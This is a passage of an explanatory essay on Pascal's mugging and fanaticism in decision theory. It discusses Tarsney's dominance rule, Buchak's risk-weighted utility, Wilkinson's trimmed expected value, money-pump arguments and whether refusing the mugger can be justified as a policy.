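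That seems far too permissive, since most ordinary choices look the same. Christian Tarsney, whose proposal Kosonen summarizes, shows it becomes much stricter if you also consider your uncertainty about everything you can't affect. Let s be the spread of that uncertainty, and suppose the probability of extreme totals falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every further distance s. Let c be the certain cost of paying and p the chance of disaster if you refuse.

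Now pick any level of total value that the world might reach without your help. Refusing leaves the world short of that level in a fraction p of the cases where it would have got there, provided that the disaster is much larger than s. Paying leaves it short only when it would have cleared the level by less than c, which is at most a fraction of about c/s. So paying dominates when

p > c/s, or in other words s > c/p.

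In the earlier example, a stranger told you that the water at a mountain hut had gone bad. You gave his story a probability of 1 in 20, and warning the guests would take you half a day. Here c/p is 0.5/0.05 = 10 days. Everyone's uncertainty about the value of the rest of the world is far larger than ten happy days, so you should warn the guests under this rule, just as you should under expected value.

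For the mugger, c is five dollars, or five ten-millionths of a victim if we value each victim at $10 million. Dividing that by 10^-20 gives 5 × 10^13, so you may refuse if your uncertainty about the rest of the world amounts to less than the suffering of about 50 trillion victims. Tarsney thinks this approach supports the intuition that we may often decline such gambles.

This rule doesn't always allow you to refuse to pay. Someone who is seriously unsure whether the future holds 10^16 lives or almost none could easily have a spread above 50 trillion, and would then have to pay. But if the probability of extreme totals falls as fast as on a bell curve, paying never dominates, however wide the curve is. So whether you may keep your five dollars can depend on how likely you think it is that the universe is extraordinarily good or bad, and there is very little evidence about that.

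### Does it help to be cautious?

When a mugger makes a threat, paying the five dollars is the cautious choice, because it is like buying insurance against the threatened harm.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which Beckstead and Thomas discuss, gives extra weight to bad outcomes. You start with the value of the worst possible outcome, then add the gain from a better one multiplied by a function of your chance of getting it. If you are risk-averse, this function might be the square of the probability, which is less than the probability itself.

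If you refuse to pay, the worst outcome is 10^52 victims and the chance of avoiding it is 1 − 10^-20. The threat therefore counts for

[1 − (1 − 10^-20)²] × 10^52 ≈ 2 × 10^32 victims,

twice as many as before. If the function is the tenth power of the probability, the threat counts for ten times as many.

Caution has the opposite effect on a promise. A 10^-20 chance that the mugger will create 10^52 happy minds now counts for (10^-20)² × 10^52 = 10^12 happy minds instead of 10^32. A trillion happy minds still outweigh five dollars if you think creating them does any good. Beckstead and Thomas note that unless utility has an upper limit, a speaker can always overcome this kind of caution with a larger promise.

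In more traditional economic models, people are risk-averse because each extra unit of value counts for less the more they already have. Losses then count for more as things get worse, which again strengthens the threat. Limiting how much harm can count requires you to be risk-seeking about losses instead. On the curve used earlier, with k at ten billion, you would prefer a coin toss between 10^52 victims and none to 100 billion victims for certain. Beckstead and Thomas find such extreme risk-seeking especially implausible.

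### What if there is no expected value?

You can multiply probabilities by stakes only if the results add up to something, and on Wilkinson's model of humanity's future they don't.

A simpler example with the same fault is the Agnesi game, in which the probability density of a total value v is, as Wilkinson gives it,

1 / [π(1 + v²)].

Good totals between 10 and 100 add about 0.73 to the expected value. Those between 100 and 1,000 add another 0.73, as does every tenfold range after that. Bad totals subtract the same amounts. The good totals therefore add up to plus infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity, so the expected value is undefined.

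One response is to adopt a utility curve that flattens out for both very good and very bad totals. Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value in a way that treats large and small totals alike. You cut equally probable slices off both ends of the distribution, average what is left, and take the limit of that average as the slices shrink to zero. For the Agnesi game, the average is 0 whatever the size of the slices. If you also save a life, every outcome and therefore the average improves by one life, so saving it is better.

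To compare options that give humanity different chances of surviving, you match their outcomes by rank, median against median and so on, and then trim. An earlier theory matched outcomes the same way but didn't trim, so it couldn't compare such options.

The extended theory violates Independence, as do the rules that ignore small probabilities, but Wilkinson shows elsewhere that any theory satisfying Independence must violate at least one of several other plausible principles. His method of trimming also looks arbitrary, since trimming one end of the distribution faster than the other could give a different answer. He replies that only equal trimming gives the right value to gambles that are symmetrical about some value. The true distribution might still be too badly behaved for his extension to handle.

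The theory doesn't avoid the conclusion that you should pay the mugger. If both options leave you with the same uncertain future, it compares them by the ordinary expected difference, which is still 10^32 victims against five dollars.

It also makes arguments about the far future more extreme. Suppose humanity's distant future follows Wilkinson's model and is more likely to be good than bad. Any increase in the probability of this future is then better than any finite benefit today. Bostrom's calculation compared a billion lives with a 10^-20 reduction in existential risk, but here a reduction of 10^-1,000 would also outweigh those lives. If the distant future is more likely to be bad than good, raising humanity's chance of reaching it is, on the same theory, worse than any finite loss today.

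This could affect the mugger's case too, because his threat, though huge, is finite. Keeping your five dollars might make a good distant future slightly more likely or slightly less likely, and you have no way to tell which. Even a slight increase would outweigh 10^52 victims, while a slight decrease would give you a far stronger reason to pay than any the mugger had given you.

### Should you refuse because anyone could ask?

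Anybody can tell the mugger's story and add as many victims as they like. Hiller and Hasan have their mugger suggest leaving his offer open permanently. He then tells readers that the next person they talk to might secretly be him, so they should give that person their wallet. If readers let any large enough claim move them, it seems they should be giving money away all day.

That looks like a good reason to refuse, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. In a dialogue by Kosonen, Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. He will create a vast number of happy planets if it lands heads, but if it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer terribly for fifty years, and then he will return with the same offer. He eventually admits that the chance of any toss ever landing heads is absurdly small, and he makes the prize large enough to compensate. Pascal accepts, the coin lands tails, and he looks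 forward to seeing Satan again in fifty years. Satan corrected the odds before Pascal accepted, so the deal involved no lie.

Pascal wouldn't accept that Satan had exploited him, because he knew he would almost certainly lose and thought the remaining chance was worth it. To show that he was irrational by his own standards, you would need a money pump, in which the loss is certain.

Kosonen describes a money pump that works on fanatics. Suppose Pascal holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg game with one happy life added to every prize. Once he knows what he has won, he can pay $100 to exchange his prize for a new ticket to the ordinary game. He always will, because a fanatic prefers that game to any finite prize. Since he foresees this and would rather have the improved game, he pays $50 in advance to remove the option to exchange. He could have kept the $50 by declining the exchange later.

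This suggests that something is wrong with Pascal's preferences, but not that he should believe the game is impossible. Kosonen considers the proposal to avoid the money pump by assigning such games zero probability, and calls it ad hoc. Beliefs should respond to evidence, and that a belief would cost you money is not evidence against it.

Some philosophers argue from betting losses to conclusions about belief. If your credences break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can sell you a set of bets that is certain to lose you money. David Lewis explained that these bets matter because they show that you hold two contradictory opinions about what the same transaction is worth, not because you might meet such a bookmaker. No comparable argument shows that assigning the mugger's claim a probability of one in 10^20 is inconsistent.

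You might feel that you *know* he is lying and should therefore leave his story out of the calculation. Kosonen also discusses this rule, which seems to match how people think. But you may know that your lottery ticket won't match all seven numbers, then stop knowing it when the first five match. If you expect that this might happen, someone can exploit you just as they could exploit the person who held a ticket for the machine.

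Your reputation can affect how likely the story is, though. Suppose, as before, that an ordinary man in an alley has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making this kind of demand, and that once he makes it you give his story a credence of 10^-19. If you become known for paying, more swindlers may try it. If every ordinary man would make the demand, hearing it would be a thousand times weaker as evidence for the story, and your credence should fall to about 10^-22. But your reputation can't lower it any further, and the mugger can offset the drop by claiming a thousand times as many victims.

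The practical case for a policy of refusing is stronger, since the policy removes the motive for threatening you. But, as with Roko's basilisk, it protects you only from those who respond to incentives. If you put no limit on how much harm could matter, and the mugger's victims were already suffering for reasons unrelated to you, the policy would not reduce what you thought was at stake when you refused him.
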